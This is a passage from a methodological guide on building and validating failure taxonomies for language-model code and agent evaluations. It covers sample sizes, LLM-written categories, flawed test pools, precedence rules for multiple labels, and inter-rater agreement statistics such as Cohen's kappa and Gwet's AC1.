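Tambon and colleagues chose their sample size with a standard formula, which asked for 323 programs to estimate percentages to within five points. That formula says how accurately a sample measures the share of a known category. Whether the sample contains every category is another question, and the arithmetic for it is simple. If a kind of failure makes up a fraction *p* of all failures, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains none of it is

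(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A sample of 10 failures has about a 90% chance of missing a category that makes up 1% of failures, and a sample of 333 has about a 3.5% chance. A team needs a sample of about 300 failures to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example.

A single batch with no new error types is therefore a poor reason to stop. Wang and colleagues found no new types in their third batch of ten, but a type that made up 5% of failures would have had a 60% chance of not appearing in that batch. Their list is more likely to be complete than this suggests, because they then labeled the rest of the 557 solutions and found no new types. Tambon and colleagues' last 200 programs give similar reassurance.

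Both results may be somewhat optimistic. The formula assumes the failures are independent, but ten attempts by one model at one function are likely to repeat the same mistake. Labellers who already have a codebook may also stretch a category to fit a new failure when they should add a new one. The calculation also applies separately to each model, so 300 failures mostly from weak models provide little evidence about a strong one.

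### Categories written by language models

Open coding is slow. Wang and colleagues spent 328 person-hours on their 557 solutions, or about 35 minutes on each. Language models can now both describe the errors and group them.

ErrorMap, which Ashury-Tahan and colleagues introduced in January 2026, works in two stages. In the first, a language model reads one failure at a time, along with the question, any reference answer, and correct answers from other models. It lists what a correct solution needs, checks the failed answer against each item, identifies the first major error, and labels it briefly in its own words. In the second stage, a model receives a batch of these labels with their frequencies and proposes categories. It revises them as more batches arrive, reviews the final list for ambiguity, and assigns every label to a category. The process can then repeat within each category to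 produce subcategories.

This closely resembles open coding, except that people doing open coding can return to the failed program when two descriptions seem alike. ErrorMap groups only the short labels, so the second stage cannot detect a bad description from the first.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues applied this method to 83 models and 35 datasets to produce ErrorAtlas, a fixed list of error categories for general use. They sampled about 10% of each model's failures on each dataset, roughly 7,000 in all, and obtained 17 categories. The most common were logical reasoning errors, missing required elements and computation errors.

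In checks of the results, about 95% of the failures fitted the list. Another model chose the assigned category over a random alternative 92% of the time. That is an easy test, because the alternative to "computation error" might be "inappropriate refusal". It does not show that the model could tell "missing required element" from "incomplete reasoning". On MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark, ErrorMap's categories for GPT-4o's errors had much the same distribution as those the benchmark's creators had assigned by hand. However, the human analysts had put 10% of the errors under "other", a category that ErrorMap's list for that benchmark lacked.

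The 17 categories are rather broad for code. Only four of the datasets are collections of short programming tasks, and the list also has to cover medical questions and tables. In the first section's example, the call to a nonexistent `.max` method could go under either "naming/symbol error" or "tool/API usage error". The tie-breaking mistake could go under either "logical reasoning error" or "specification misinterpretation".

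In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026) argue that each agent system needs its own list of failure categories. Their tool, AdaMAST, fixes three headings in advance, based on where a repair would be made. System-level failures call for changes to the harness, role-specific failures for changes to one agent's job, and domain-specific failures for more knowledge of the task. Language models write all the categories under these headings from the system's execution traces, the step-by-step records of its runs.

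AdaMAST first identifies the system's domain, its roles and any recurring behaviour. It then proposes categories under each heading, and removes duplicates and any category without evidence in the traces. Four language models then separately label five held-out traces. AdaMAST accepts the list if their average agreement reaches a kappa of 0.75 and the categories cover enough of the failures. Otherwise it merges, adds or relabels categories and tries again, for up to five rounds.

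Cemri and colleagues point out that this test shows only that labellers can apply the list consistently, since four models could all agree on a wrong label. They also compared the labels with those of human experts on TRAIL, a collection of annotated agent traces. Labels based on AdaMAST's categories agreed with the experts' labels with a kappa of 0.682, compared with 0.516 for TRAIL's own handwritten categories.

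Lists of error categories for six domains had little in common. The average overlap between two lists, meaning the categories they share divided by all the categories in either, was 0.14. At that overlap, two lists of 20 categories would share about five. Cemri and colleagues take this as evidence that no fixed list would be enough. It may be, but language models can also give the same failure different names on different occasions, so the figure needs to be compared with the overlap between two lists made for the same system.

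The practical advantage over a fixed list is less clear. Cemri and colleagues gave a coding agent failure categories to check its work against and measured how many tasks it solved on a small version of the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. The agent solved 70% with AdaMAST's categories and 68% with MAST, an earlier fixed list of 14 failure modes, a difference of one task in fifty. With only free-text criticism of its work, it solved 60%, so having a list at all seems to have helped more than tailoring it.

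### Writing a usable category

Whoever proposes the categories, somebody has to decide which to keep. A category should describe something that a labeller can observe in the output and that made the output fail. A labeller can compare the program with the prompt to check whether "the program does a different task from the one in the prompt", but would have to guess whether "the model misunderstood the task". Tambon and colleagues' "silly mistake" category may not meet the second requirement, because redundant conditions and needless conversions may have no effect on the result.

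Categories also need to be distinct, and the best way to find overlaps is to write down how each category differs from the ones most similar to it. For example, a call to a nonexistent method could be labelled a "hallucinated object" or a "wrong attribute" unless the codebook specifies which label applies.

The right level of detail depends on the purpose and on the number of failures. Bavota's 87 types suit a catalogue of things to look for. In a comparison of two models with 100 failures each, 87 categories would leave most counts at zero, one or two. But "syntax error" would be too broad for the trained models that added extra brackets, because that one mistake explains nearly all of their unparseable programs and a simple check could catch it.

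The following entry shows what a complete definition might look like. It expands BenchCAD's F07, "incomplete update", with illustrative rules, and uses this plate with four mounting holes as its example:

```python
result = (
    cq.Workplane("XY").box(80, 60, 10)
    .faces(">Z").workplane()
    .pushPoints([(-30, 20), (30, 20)]).hole(6)     # rear pair
    .pushPoints([(-30, -20), (30, -20)]).hole(6)   # front pair
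)
```

| Part of the entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Name | Incomplete update |
| Definition | The instruction covers several features. The program makes the requested change correctly to at least one of them and leaves at least one unchanged. |
| How to check | List every feature the instruction covers, find each one in the program, and mark it as changed or unchanged. |
| Include | Repeated features such as holes, legs or teeth, whether the instruction counts them ("all four holes") or names them as a group ("the mounting holes"). |
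| Exclude | Every feature changes, but to the wrong number: use "wrong value". No feature changes: use "almost no change". |
| Example | The instruction is "Increase the diameter of all four mounting holes to 8." The program changes the first `hole(6)` to `hole(8)` and leaves the second as it was. |
| Near miss | The program changes both calls to `hole(7)`. This is "wrong value". |
| Borderline case | If the instruction does not make clear which features it covers, mark the task as unclear and do not assign a category. |
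| Possible cue | The edit closes only part of the IoU gap, about half of it in this example. Many other errors do the same, so a person has to confirm the label. |

The near miss and the exclusions are probably the most useful parts, since labellers rarely need help with obvious cases. The definition also leaves out why the model stopped halfway, which the program does not show.

Finally, every codebook needs somewhere to put failures that fit no category. It is worth having two classes for these, as Ashury-Tahan and colleagues did when checking ErrorAtlas: "other", for failures that the labeller understands but the list does not cover, and "hard to analyse", for failures that the labeller cannot work out. A growing number of failures under "hard to analyse" suggests that labellers need more information, such as logs or a rendered part. If "other" grows, the team should take those failures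 back to the second step of open coding and look for a missing category.

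## What exactly gets a label, and what happens when a failure fits several categories?

Before applying a codebook, the team has to decide which outputs to label and whether a label describes a whole program or one mistake in it. It also needs a rule for failures that fit two categories. These choices can change the final table even if the models and their programs stay the same.

### Which outputs belong in the pool?

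The set of outputs that failed their tests is an imperfect pool to label, because it includes some correct outputs and omits some incorrect ones that passed.

Sharifloo and colleagues gave six models one attempt at each of 865 tasks and found 114 that every model failed. Of those, 76 came from BigCodeBench-Hard, which tests the use of software libraries, and 35 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems. The vague prompts were in BigCodeBench-Hard, where models sometimes had to guess the column names in an output file. The paper doesn't give the number of tasks with this problem, so readers can't subtract them from the 114.

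Selecting the tasks that every model fails also concentrates such faults. If 20 of the 865 tasks had tests that no reasonable program could pass, they would make up about 2% of all tasks but about 18% of the 114 selected.

A labeller needs to see the prompt and the test as well as the program, because it can be hard to tell whether a failure is the model's mistake. One LiveCodeBench task required the answer in quotation marks, and the models returned 23 instead of "23". Whether this was their mistake depends on how clearly the prompt stated the format.

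The scoring software can also be at fault. Prejzner (2026), in *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, tested three language models on requests in Polish that required calling simulated weather tools. An early version of the scorer could fail a model for a slightly different final number if the model had rounded an intermediate result, which affected 14 of 96 arithmetic failures. The scorer also rejected correct numbers returned as numbers instead of text.

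A third fault, harder to notice, was that the scorer for one set of ten tasks failed any model that used a tool, although the prompt never prohibited tools. The largest model used them every time and failed all ten tasks, even though four of its answers were correct. Prejzner added the missing instruction and ran the tasks again. The model stopped using tools and passed one of the ten. In eight of them, it now averaged all four temperature readings when the task asked for only two. The score had barely changed, but the main error had gone from "forbidden tool call" to "wrong readings".

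A similar problem arises when models write whole applications. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation*, asked GPT-5.2 to write a library for hiding messages in files. Its code passed 17% of the tests when the prompt omitted the module names that the tests used, and 67% when the prompt included them. Without those names, an annotator would have labeled the broken imports as the model's errors.

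Checks can also pass incorrect output, which leaves those failures out. Wang and colleagues' 19 incorrect HumanEval programs passed every test, and a CAD agent can report success after building the wrong shape. In *3DCodeEdit* (2026), a benchmark of edits to 3D programs, a model checks pictures of the result against a checklist. Its judgments matched a human's on 90.4% of 210 checklist items, so some incorrect edits probably pass and some correct ones fail.

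An answer can also be right without being well supported. *CTBench* (Yan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on diagnosing faults in telecom networks. GPT-5.5 got 60 diagnoses exactly right, but in 47 of them it skipped at least one check on the experts' list. It may still have had enough evidence, but if it was guessing, a failure taxonomy would not show it, because only incorrect answers are collected for labeling.

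The two kinds of test error can cancel out in the pass rate but still distort the categories. Suppose a model writes 100 incorrect programs. The tests catch every crash but miss 20 programs that mishandle an edge case, and they reject 20 correct programs over a formatting rule that the prompt never stated, so they still report 100 failures.

| Category | Incorrect programs | Programs in the pool |
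|---|---|---|
| Crash | 50 | 50 |
| Edge case mishandled | 50 | 30 |
| Wrong format | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

The pass rate is right, but a fifth of the pool belongs to a category that should be empty.

Evaluators can check for both problems before labelling. Pan and colleagues kept only tests that the original human-written project passed. They then inserted two defects per task, 76 in all, and their functional tests caught every one, though the tests might still miss subtler defects than the kinds they inserted. A test that accepts the original project could also reject a different correct program. Prejzner checked for this problem with rounding by confirming that each rebuilt arithmetic task accepted both an exact solution and one that rounded along the way, and rejected a wrong value.

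If labellers still find an unclear prompt or a faulty test, they should give the output a separate status, such as "task unclear" or "scoring fault", and report how many outputs received each one. Deleting these outputs without counting them would hide how reliable the benchmark is. It is also worth inspecting a random sample of the programs that passed.

### The whole program, each fault, or the first error?

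Consider an invented task. The function `top_mean(text, n)` receives scores separated by commas, such as "7.5,9,6". It must return the mean of the `n` highest scores, or of all the scores if there are fewer than `n`. A model writes this:

```python
def top_mean(text, n):
    scores = [int(s) for s in text.split(",")]
    scores.sort()
    return sum(scores[:n]) / n
```

The program has three faults. `int` cannot convert "7.5", so any decimal score causes a crash. `sort` puts the lowest scores first, so the program averages the wrong end of the list. The last line divides by `n` even when there are fewer than `n` scores.

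| What the label describes | Question for the labeller | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The whole program | What is the main thing wrong with it? | Wrong selection |
| Each fault | What would have to change? | Wrong conversion, wrong selection, edge case mishandled |
| The first error | Where does it first depart from a correct solution? | Wrong conversion |

Labelling the whole program is quick, and each failure counts once, which suits comparisons between models. But labellers have to judge which of a program's mistakes matters most. One might choose the selection error because it affects most inputs, while another might choose the conversion error because it is the one in the log.

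Labelling each fault gives a developer a full list of repairs. But the codebook needs a rule for counting faults, since a program that misuses `int` in three places could have one fault or three. Programs with many mistakes also contribute more labels, so weak models can dominate the totals. And if a program takes a hopeless approach from the start, there may be no sensible way to count its faults.

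Labeling the first error makes sense when a model works in steps, because later mistakes often follow from earlier ones. ErrorMap looks for the first major error in an answer, and *3DCodeEdit* classifies each failed edit by the first stage at which it goes wrong. In a finished program, which error comes first can be arbitrary. If two independent functions each contain a mistake, swapping their positions in the file changes which mistake gets labeled without changing what the program does.

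An early error can also hide later ones. With the input "7.5,9,6", `top_mean` crashes before it reaches the sorting mistake, so a labeller who relies on the log will see only one fault. The same happens with whole applications. An application that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote for Pan and colleagues tried to import a missing module, so the tests could not start.

They gave each failed case one primary category, and put 17.2% of cases in the category for programs that could not be built, imported or tested. Those programs may well have behaved incorrectly too, but nobody can tell until someone gets them running. Labellers should therefore mark their other categories as "not assessed", because leaving them blank would suggest that the programs had no other faults.

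The paper also leaves unclear whether a "case" is a whole application or a single failed test. Each project has about 11 functional tests, so one missing module could count as one case or about 11.

### One label or several?

If every failure gets exactly one label, the shares add up to 100% and are easy to compare, but two of the three faults in `top_mean` go unrecorded.

Allowing several labels avoids this, but the totals then need more explanation. Sharifloo and colleagues found four patterns in the 114 tasks and allowed more than one per task:

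| Pattern | Example | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed or incomplete algorithm | A sales forecast makes no allowance for trends that change direction | 67 |
| Wrong problem mapping | The model solves a familiar bracket-matching problem in place of the one set | 45 |
| Formatting mistake | The answer lacks the required quotation marks | 42 |
| Edge case mishandled | The program converts files in a folder but ignores its subfolders | 29 |

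The counts add up to 183. A flawed algorithm appears in 59% of the tasks but accounts for only 37% of the labels. Both figures are correct, so a report has to specify which one it uses. Each task covers six programs, one from each model, and the table does not show how many of the 684 programs had a flawed algorithm.

One fault can produce several labels. In Prejzner's tests, models had to write `call_tool` in one field and the name of the tool in another. The smallest model often put the tool's name in the first field, so the software rejected the step and recorded a format error. Because the tool never ran, the required sequence of calls was incomplete, and the software also recorded a wrong tool order. Labellers can handle such cases by marking one label as a consequence of another.

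### How a precedence rule works

Evaluators choose one label from several with a precedence rule, a fixed order in which the first category that applies becomes the label. Yan and colleagues describe theirs in detail. In their diagnosis tasks, an agent had to identify every independent fault in a network by device, affected part or address, and fault type. Three telecom experts separately labelled the incorrect answers of two agents and then discussed their disagreements.

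| Order | Category | GPT-5.5 in Codex | Qwen3.7-Max in HermesAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No usable answer | 1 | 12 |
| 2 | A fault is missing | 28 | 32 |
| 3 | The answer includes an extra fault | 1 | 16 |
| 4 | Wrong kind of fault | 23 | 16 |
| 5 | Right kind of fault, wrong place | 13 | 18 |
| | Total | 66 | 94 |

The order makes sense because an empty answer gives the experts nothing to compare, and if an answer lists too few or too many faults, they cannot match it item by item with the correct answer. They considered the last two categories only when the lists were comparable.

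GPT-5.5's 13 answers in the last category put a fault in the wrong place and had no problem higher in the order. Other answers may also have misplaced a fault but been counted under a missing fault instead. So 13 is the minimum number of answers with a misplaced fault, and the paper does not report the total.

In one of the paper's examples, the correct answer was a redundancy fault on a particular firewall. Qwen3.7-Max reported a redundancy fault on a different firewall and added a routing fault that was not in the correct answer. The experts chose "extra fault" because that category comes before "wrong place" in the order.

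The answer never named the right firewall, so strictly speaking it also omitted the true fault, and "missing fault" comes even earlier in the precedence order. The experts presumably treated the redundancy fault as present but misplaced. A precedence rule only chooses among categories that apply, so the codebook must also specify whether a misplaced fault counts as missing.

### When the order decides the result

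Prejzner's study, published in September 2026, shows how much can depend on the order. It concerns quantisation, storing a model's internal numbers with fewer bits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Prejzner tested Bielik-11B, its smaller derivative Bielik-Minitron-7B, and Llama-PLLuM-8B, each at six levels from 8 bits to 2 bits. The outputs were sequences of tool calls and answers, not programs.

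He classified failures on 25 tasks that involved arithmetic. The scorer had already attached tags to each run, such as "wrong final answer" or "invalid JSON" (a formatting error), and a script turned the tags into one label:

1. If the final answer was wrong, the script chose "arithmetic", with a separate label for answers close enough to be rounding errors.
2. Otherwise, if there was a format error, it chose "protocol".
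3. Otherwise, if the final answer was missing, the tools ran in the wrong order or the model made a prohibited call, it chose "tool fixation".
4. Anything else was "other".

PLLuM failed 140 times across the six levels, and the script labelled 130 of those failures "arithmetic", but many of them may not be calculation errors. Only 39 of the 140 failures had tags from a single category. In 90 of them, a wrong final answer came with a tag for tool fixation, usually because the tools ran in the wrong order. If a model calls the wrong tools, its final number may be wrong even if its arithmetic is correct.

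Reversing the order would relabel the other 101 failures, or 72%. Prejzner does not list the resulting totals, but his published counts are enough to work them out:

| Label | Original order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 130 | 35 |
| Protocol | 6 | 5 |
| Tool fixation | 4 | 100 |

The same 140 failures could therefore be reported as evidence of poor arithmetic or of poor tool use. The other two models had the same problem. Only 30 of the 7B model's 129 failures and 23 of the 11B model's 84 had tags from a single category. None of the 7B model's 21 failures at 6 bits did.

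Prejzner therefore based his description of PLLuM on counts of all the tags, which do not depend on the order, and did not conclude that its main weakness was arithmetic. In its full 8-bit run, PLLuM had 74 tags for wrong content and 29 for wrong format, while the 11B model had 15 and 43. He concluded that PLLuM mostly followed the required format but got the task itself wrong, in both its values and its tool calls.

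He also didn't use the labels to support any claim about the 2-bit models. All three models collapsed between 3 bits and 2 bits, with the 11B model falling from 48 passes in 67 tasks to 3, but he could show that by counting passes and failures. He used the length of the runs to describe how the models failed. At 2 bits, the 11B model's typical failure lasted one step, and in 37 of its 64 failures it gave a final answer immediately without calling a tool. The 7B model's typical failure lasted four steps and used about six times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes).

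Most of the 7B model's failures at 8 bits had both protocol and tool-fixation tags, and they were labeled "protocol" only because that category came before tool-fixation in the order. Prejzner found better evidence by reading the raw output, which showed the misplaced tool names. In a group of six tasks that all failed this way, five passed after software corrected the names.

The 72% figure will not apply to every taxonomy, because a run with several tool calls can be tagged at many points, while a short program may have only one fault. But any study that uses a precedence rule can make the same check.

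### Store every label and choose one afterwards

The practical rule is to record every label that applies, derive the single label afterwards, and publish how often the order decided it. For `top_mean`, the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Status | Valid failure: the task is clear and the test is correct |
| All labels | Wrong conversion (line 2), wrong selection (line 3), edge case mishandled (line 4) |
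| Consequences of another label | None |
| Not assessed | None |
| Single label | Wrong conversion, because crashes come first in the order |
| Did the order decide it? | Yes |

If labellers record every category that fits a failure, rather than stopping at the first, another researcher can apply a different order of priority without inspecting the program again. Zhang and colleagues' BenchCAD publishes neither the full set of labels nor an order, so readers cannot check how a different order would change its charts.

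Complete records also give a range for each category's count. Whatever the order, the count is at least the number of failures with only that label and at most the number that have it at all. For PLLuM, "arithmetic" ranges from 35 to 130 failures and "tool fixation" from 4 to 100. When two models attempt the same tasks, the order can change which one has the higher count in a category only if their ranges overlap.

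The team should choose the categories' order of precedence before it sees the results and use the same order for every model. The best order depends on the taxonomy's purpose. Someone designing an automatic repair tool might put crashes first, because nothing else can be tested until the program runs, while someone studying whether models follow instructions might put misread instructions first.

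Recording every label takes longer, since labellers have to keep looking after they find the first fault. If the team can't do this for the whole pool, it can label a random sample in full and use that to estimate how often the result depends on the order.

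## Would two people give the same label?

Even when a record lists every label for a failure, the labels depend on who chose them. If another person using the same codebook would often choose different labels, a chart of failures by category partly reflects who did the labelling. To check this, evaluators have at least two people label the same failures separately and measure how often they agree.

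### From practice set to final label

1. The labellers practise on a pilot set and talk through their answers.
2. Each of them labels a new set of failures alone.
3. The team measures agreement on these first labels, before anyone discusses them.
4. The labellers, or another person, settle each disagreement. The usual name for this is adjudication.
5. The team rewrites the definitions that caused trouble.
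6. The labellers repeat the second and third steps on failures that nobody has seen yet.

Agreement has to be calculated from the labels people gave before adjudication, because adjudication resolves their disagreements. Repeating the test after revising the rules needs new failures, because a rule written to settle a dispute about one failure will produce agreement on that failure even if it doesn't help with others.

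Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Validity*, followed much of this procedure, though they studied school pupils' mistakes in maths tutoring. They set aside 330 tutoring excerpts to develop a codebook and revised it over about ten rounds, testing each revision on excerpts they hadn't used to make it. Two researchers then separately labelled 100 new excerpts with five kinds of mistake or "not applicable". They still disagreed on 29, and spent about 90 minutes settling those.

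Giving each failure to only one person takes less work. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), three experts divided up the logs of failed agent runs, marked the labels they were unsure of, and discussed those. They also checked one another's labels for consistency. This can catch mistakes, but it doesn't show how often two experts working independently would have disagreed.

Whichever approach a team takes, it should hide from labelers which model wrote each program. It should also avoid giving one person all of model A's failures and another person all of model B's. If the second person is more inclined to choose "wrong selector", that habit will look like a difference between the models.

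### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two people sort 100 failed CAD edits into BenchCAD's capability layers and use only two of them, L2 (CAD operations) and L4 (spatial reasoning and code synthesis).

| | Second labeller: L2 | Second labeller: L4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First labeller: L2 | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| First labeller: L4 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

They agree on 85% of the failures. But both chose L2 most of the time, so they would often have agreed without looking at the programs. If they had given out the same numbers of labels at random, both would have chosen L2 for about 0.88 × 0.87 = 76.56% of failures and L4 for 0.12 × 0.13 = 1.56%, or 78.12% in total. Cohen's kappa measures how far they got from there towards perfect agreement:

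kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.7812) / (1 − 0.7812) = 0.31.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

Kappa is low because one category dominates. If the labellers had agreed on 43 L2 failures and 42 L4 failures, with the same 15 disagreements, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa would have been 0.70.

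Researchers disagree about whether kappa should fall in this way, as Moons and Vandervieren (2025) explain in *Measuring agreement among several raters*. The statistician Gwet objects that kappa's estimate of chance agreement treats every label as if the labeller had assigned it at random. Kraemer and colleagues reply that high reliability is very hard to achieve when nearly all the cases are alike.

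In this example, the low kappa does point to a real weakness. At least one person chose L4 for 20 of the failures, but both chose it for only 5. Their totals are almost identical, so a chart of the layers would look much the same whoever made it. However, someone reading through the L4 failures would get a rather different set depending on whose labels they used.

Krippendorff's alpha, another common measure, compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of labellers, even if some of them did not label every failure, but it doesn't solve the problem of a dominant category. Here alpha is 0.32.

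Gwet's own measure, AC1, has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement as

Σ p(1 − p) / (K − 1),

where K is the number of categories, p is a category's average share of the labels, and the sum runs over all categories. The average shares here are 0.875 and 0.125, so chance agreement is 0.219 instead of 0.781, and AC1 is 0.81.

The gap can be even wider. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, had three evaluators record whether each of 57 clinical trials had randomised individuals or whole communities. Observed agreement was 84%, but kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88. The paper recommends AC1 for general use, but its data give a reason for caution. One evaluator never chose "community", so all three never agreed on that category for any trial, and the high AC1 does not show that they could recognise a community-randomised trial.

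AC1 can also be high when labellers are guessing. Two labellers who ignored the programs and assigned L2 and L4 at random, in the proportions of the worked case, would on average have a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.72. Publishing the table of counts is safest, because readers can calculate either measure from it.

### Which categories cause the disagreements?

Overall kappa can be high even when labellers can't apply one of the categories reliably. Suppose the same two people had used BenchCAD's finer codes, in which F04 (wrong axis), F05 (wrong selector) and F06 (almost no change) all belong to L2, and F08 (compositional mismatch) is the only code in L4. A confusion table would show which codes they mixed up, with the first labeller's choices as rows and the second's as columns.

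| | F04 | F05 | F06 | F08 | Kappa for this code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F04 | 18 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.47 |
| F05 | 10 | 22 | 2 | 7 | 0.27 |
| F06 | 1 | 2 | 16 | 0 | 0.81 |
| F08 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 0.31 |

The last column gives the kappa for each code, treated as a yes-or-no decision. The overall kappa of 0.45 is close to the value for F04, but much lower than the value for F06 and higher than the value for F05. Of the 39 disagreements, 18 are between F04 and F05 and 13 are between F05 and F08, so those two boundaries need clearer rules.

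Each figure also needs a confidence interval. The 95% interval for F08 is wide, roughly 0.05 to 0.58, because only 20 of the failures involve that code. Double-labelling more failures would narrow it. The team could also deliberately select more failures of the rare kind, as Cohn and colleagues did with the mistakes that were hardest to tell apart, but this changes how common each category is in the sample, which also changes kappa.

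*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement in this detail for 536 failed runs of multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents work together on a task. Three people with software-engineering backgrounds separately chose every category that applied. A fourth then reviewed each run and made the final decision. The kappas below are Fleiss' kappa, a version for three or more labellers.

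| Category | Agreement between pairs | Kappa (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Violates a constraint of the task | 93.9% | 0.70 (0.62–0.77) |
| Repeats itself or stalls | 79.2% | 0.37 (0.31–0.44) |
| Leaves an error or obstacle unresolved | 86.2% | 0.72 (0.67–0.76) |
| Plan, action and outcome do not match | 88.4% | 0.69 (0.63–0.75) |

Agreement was clearly lowest for repetition, whose interval does not overlap with any of the others. Repetition is hard to label because trying again is often sensible. Luan and colleagues drew up a rule that repetition counts only once it is clear from the run that the current plan cannot succeed, so one justified retry does not count. They leave a wider independent relabelling to future work.

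Ordinary kappa assumes that each labeller picks exactly one category, which is a problem for teams that record every label that fits. Moons and Vandervieren offer a version for several labels. It calculates observed and chance agreement for each category as a yes-or-no decision, then combines them:

kappa = Σ (observed − chance) / Σ (1 − chance).

### Layers can look more reliable than categories

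In the confusion table, the labellers chose the same code for 61 failures. They chose the same layer for 85, because in 24 of their disagreements both codes were in L2. Grouping codes into layers can never reduce the percentage of agreement, since two people who choose the same code also choose the same layer.

Grouping the categories into layers lowers kappa here from 0.45 to 0.31, because nearly 90% of the labels end up in L2. Grouping often raises kappa when the labellers mostly confuse categories within a layer and the layers are of similar size.

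Researchers therefore have to state which level their agreement figure describes. Cemri and colleagues require a kappa of 0.75 before AdaMAST accepts a list. That kappa measures agreement on the three broad headings, not on the individual failure codes under them, so a list could pass even if its codes were hard to tell apart.

For nested categories, Moons and Vandervieren count a labeller's decision about a subcategory only if the labeller chose the category above it. They would not count someone who put a failure in L4 as rejecting F04, F05 and F06, which fall outside L4. This separates disagreement about the layer from disagreement about the subcategory within it.

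### Two taxonomies with high agreement

Filippelli, Taherkhani and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench*, studied bug-reproduction tests, which should fail on the faulty version of a project and pass on the fixed one. They used two tools, each with GPT-4o-mini and with GPT-5-mini. OpenHands is a general coding agent, while AssertFlip first writes a test that passes on the faulty code and then reverses its check.

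The researchers generated 994 tests, 435 of which did not work as intended. Two of the researchers agreed on six starting categories and labelled the failures separately, with a third breaking ties. They skipped any failure that fitted none of the six, then agreed on new categories and labelled the skipped ones. They grouped the resulting ten categories into three classes.

| Class | Category | Meaning | Failures |
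|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical failure (258) | Environment error | The test environment breaks before the test runs | 120 |
| | Wrong API call | The test misuses a library | 101 |
| | Output format inconsistency | The logic is right, but the test expects a different format | 26 |
| | Not implemented | The tool provides no test | 7 |
| | Incorrect file reference | The test refers to the wrong file path | 4 |
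| Misimplementation (158) | Logical failure | The steps are valid but do not trigger the bug | 65 |
| | Incorrect assertion | The test checks the wrong variable or state | 58 |
| | Incorrect input or mock | The input, or an object standing in for a real one, is wrong | 35 |
| Requirement misunderstanding (19) | Edge-case logic | The test does not deal with an edge case properly | 13 |
| | Function logic | The test misinterprets the written description | 6 |

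The starting list did not include environment errors, which became the largest category. The four categories added later account for 189 of the 435 failures. OpenHands with GPT-4o-mini produced 81 of the 120 environment errors. Across all categories, it failed on 180 of its 196 tests, while OpenHands with GPT-5-mini failed on 182 of 464. AssertFlip failed on 28 of 71 tests with GPT-4o-mini and 45 of 263 with GPT-5-mini.

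The labellers' kappa was 0.953. Many of the labels were probably easy to agree on, because an error trace often shows directly that the environment broke or that a file was missing. Others required more judgement. For example, one test ignored an instruction to use Django's migrations library, which left it with an invalid environment. The researchers labelled this a misunderstanding of the description, but someone else might reasonably have called it an environment error.

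The researchers do not say whether the kappa describes the ten categories or the three classes, and they give no figures for individual categories. If it covers all ten, it corresponds to about 17 disagreements in 435. The three smallest categories together contain 17 failures, so the labellers could have disagreed about every one and still reached roughly the same kappa. The researchers also developed the final categories on the same failures they were labelling, so nobody has yet tested the finished list on new failures.

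MAST, AdaMAST's predecessor for multi-agent systems, has a kappa of 0.88. The work involved six expert annotators and covered more than 200 tasks in seven systems. The team developed the list through repeated agreement studies designed to bring the annotators' interpretations together, so people who have only the written definitions may agree less.

Luan and colleagues' results suggest that this happens, since they derived their four categories from MAST. The category with a kappa of 0.37 combines two MAST failure modes, repeating a step and failing to recognize when to stop. Their study doesn't test MAST directly, because they merged and extended its definitions and studied different runs.

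### How high is high enough?

Researchers often describe kappa values using a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. On that scale, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary.

Other thresholds are not settled either. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) uses 0.60 as the minimum for strong agreement but notes that many texts recommend 0.80. Cohn and colleagues chose 0.70 in advance and stress that it is not a universal threshold. Their two researchers reached an agreement of 0.588, which is below all three thresholds.

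The choice of formula can also change how agreement is described, even when the labels stay the same. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, a study of psychiatric diagnoses, one pair of raters had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757. On the Landis and Koch scale, the first value is "moderate" agreement and the second is "substantial". *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against using the scale this way because AC1 and kappa values are not comparable.

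Sampling error adds to the problem. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.398 for one of the judgements its four experts made about failed multi-agent runs. That is just below "moderate", and a few different labels could have raised it into that range.

Checking whether the disagreements affect the conclusion is more useful than judging the kappa score alone. If a team claims that model A makes more selector errors than model B, it can repeat the comparison with each labeller's original labels. If both sets show a clear difference in the same direction, a modest kappa matters less. If only one does, the claim is in doubt even if the agreement is rated "substantial".

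### Agreeing on the wrong label

Two people can agree on every label and still be wrong. If a codebook tells them to label every `AttributeError` as "nonexistent function", their kappa will be high, but some of the labels will be false because the error can have other causes.

Shared mistakes can also come from the labellers' own judgement. In the study by Luan and colleagues, the fourth reviewer removed 16 labels that all three labellers had assigned for violating a task constraint, and added 123 that none of them had chosen, including 86 for repetition. The reviewer may not have been right every time, but in each case either the reviewer or all three labellers made a mistake.

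Language models can share mistakes too. The three models Cohn and colleagues tested agreed with one another more than with the final human labels (kappas of 0.76 to 0.78, against 0.52 to 0.60). In one excerpt, the recording cut off a pupil's answer, so the researchers withheld a diagnosis, but all three models reported a conceptual gap.

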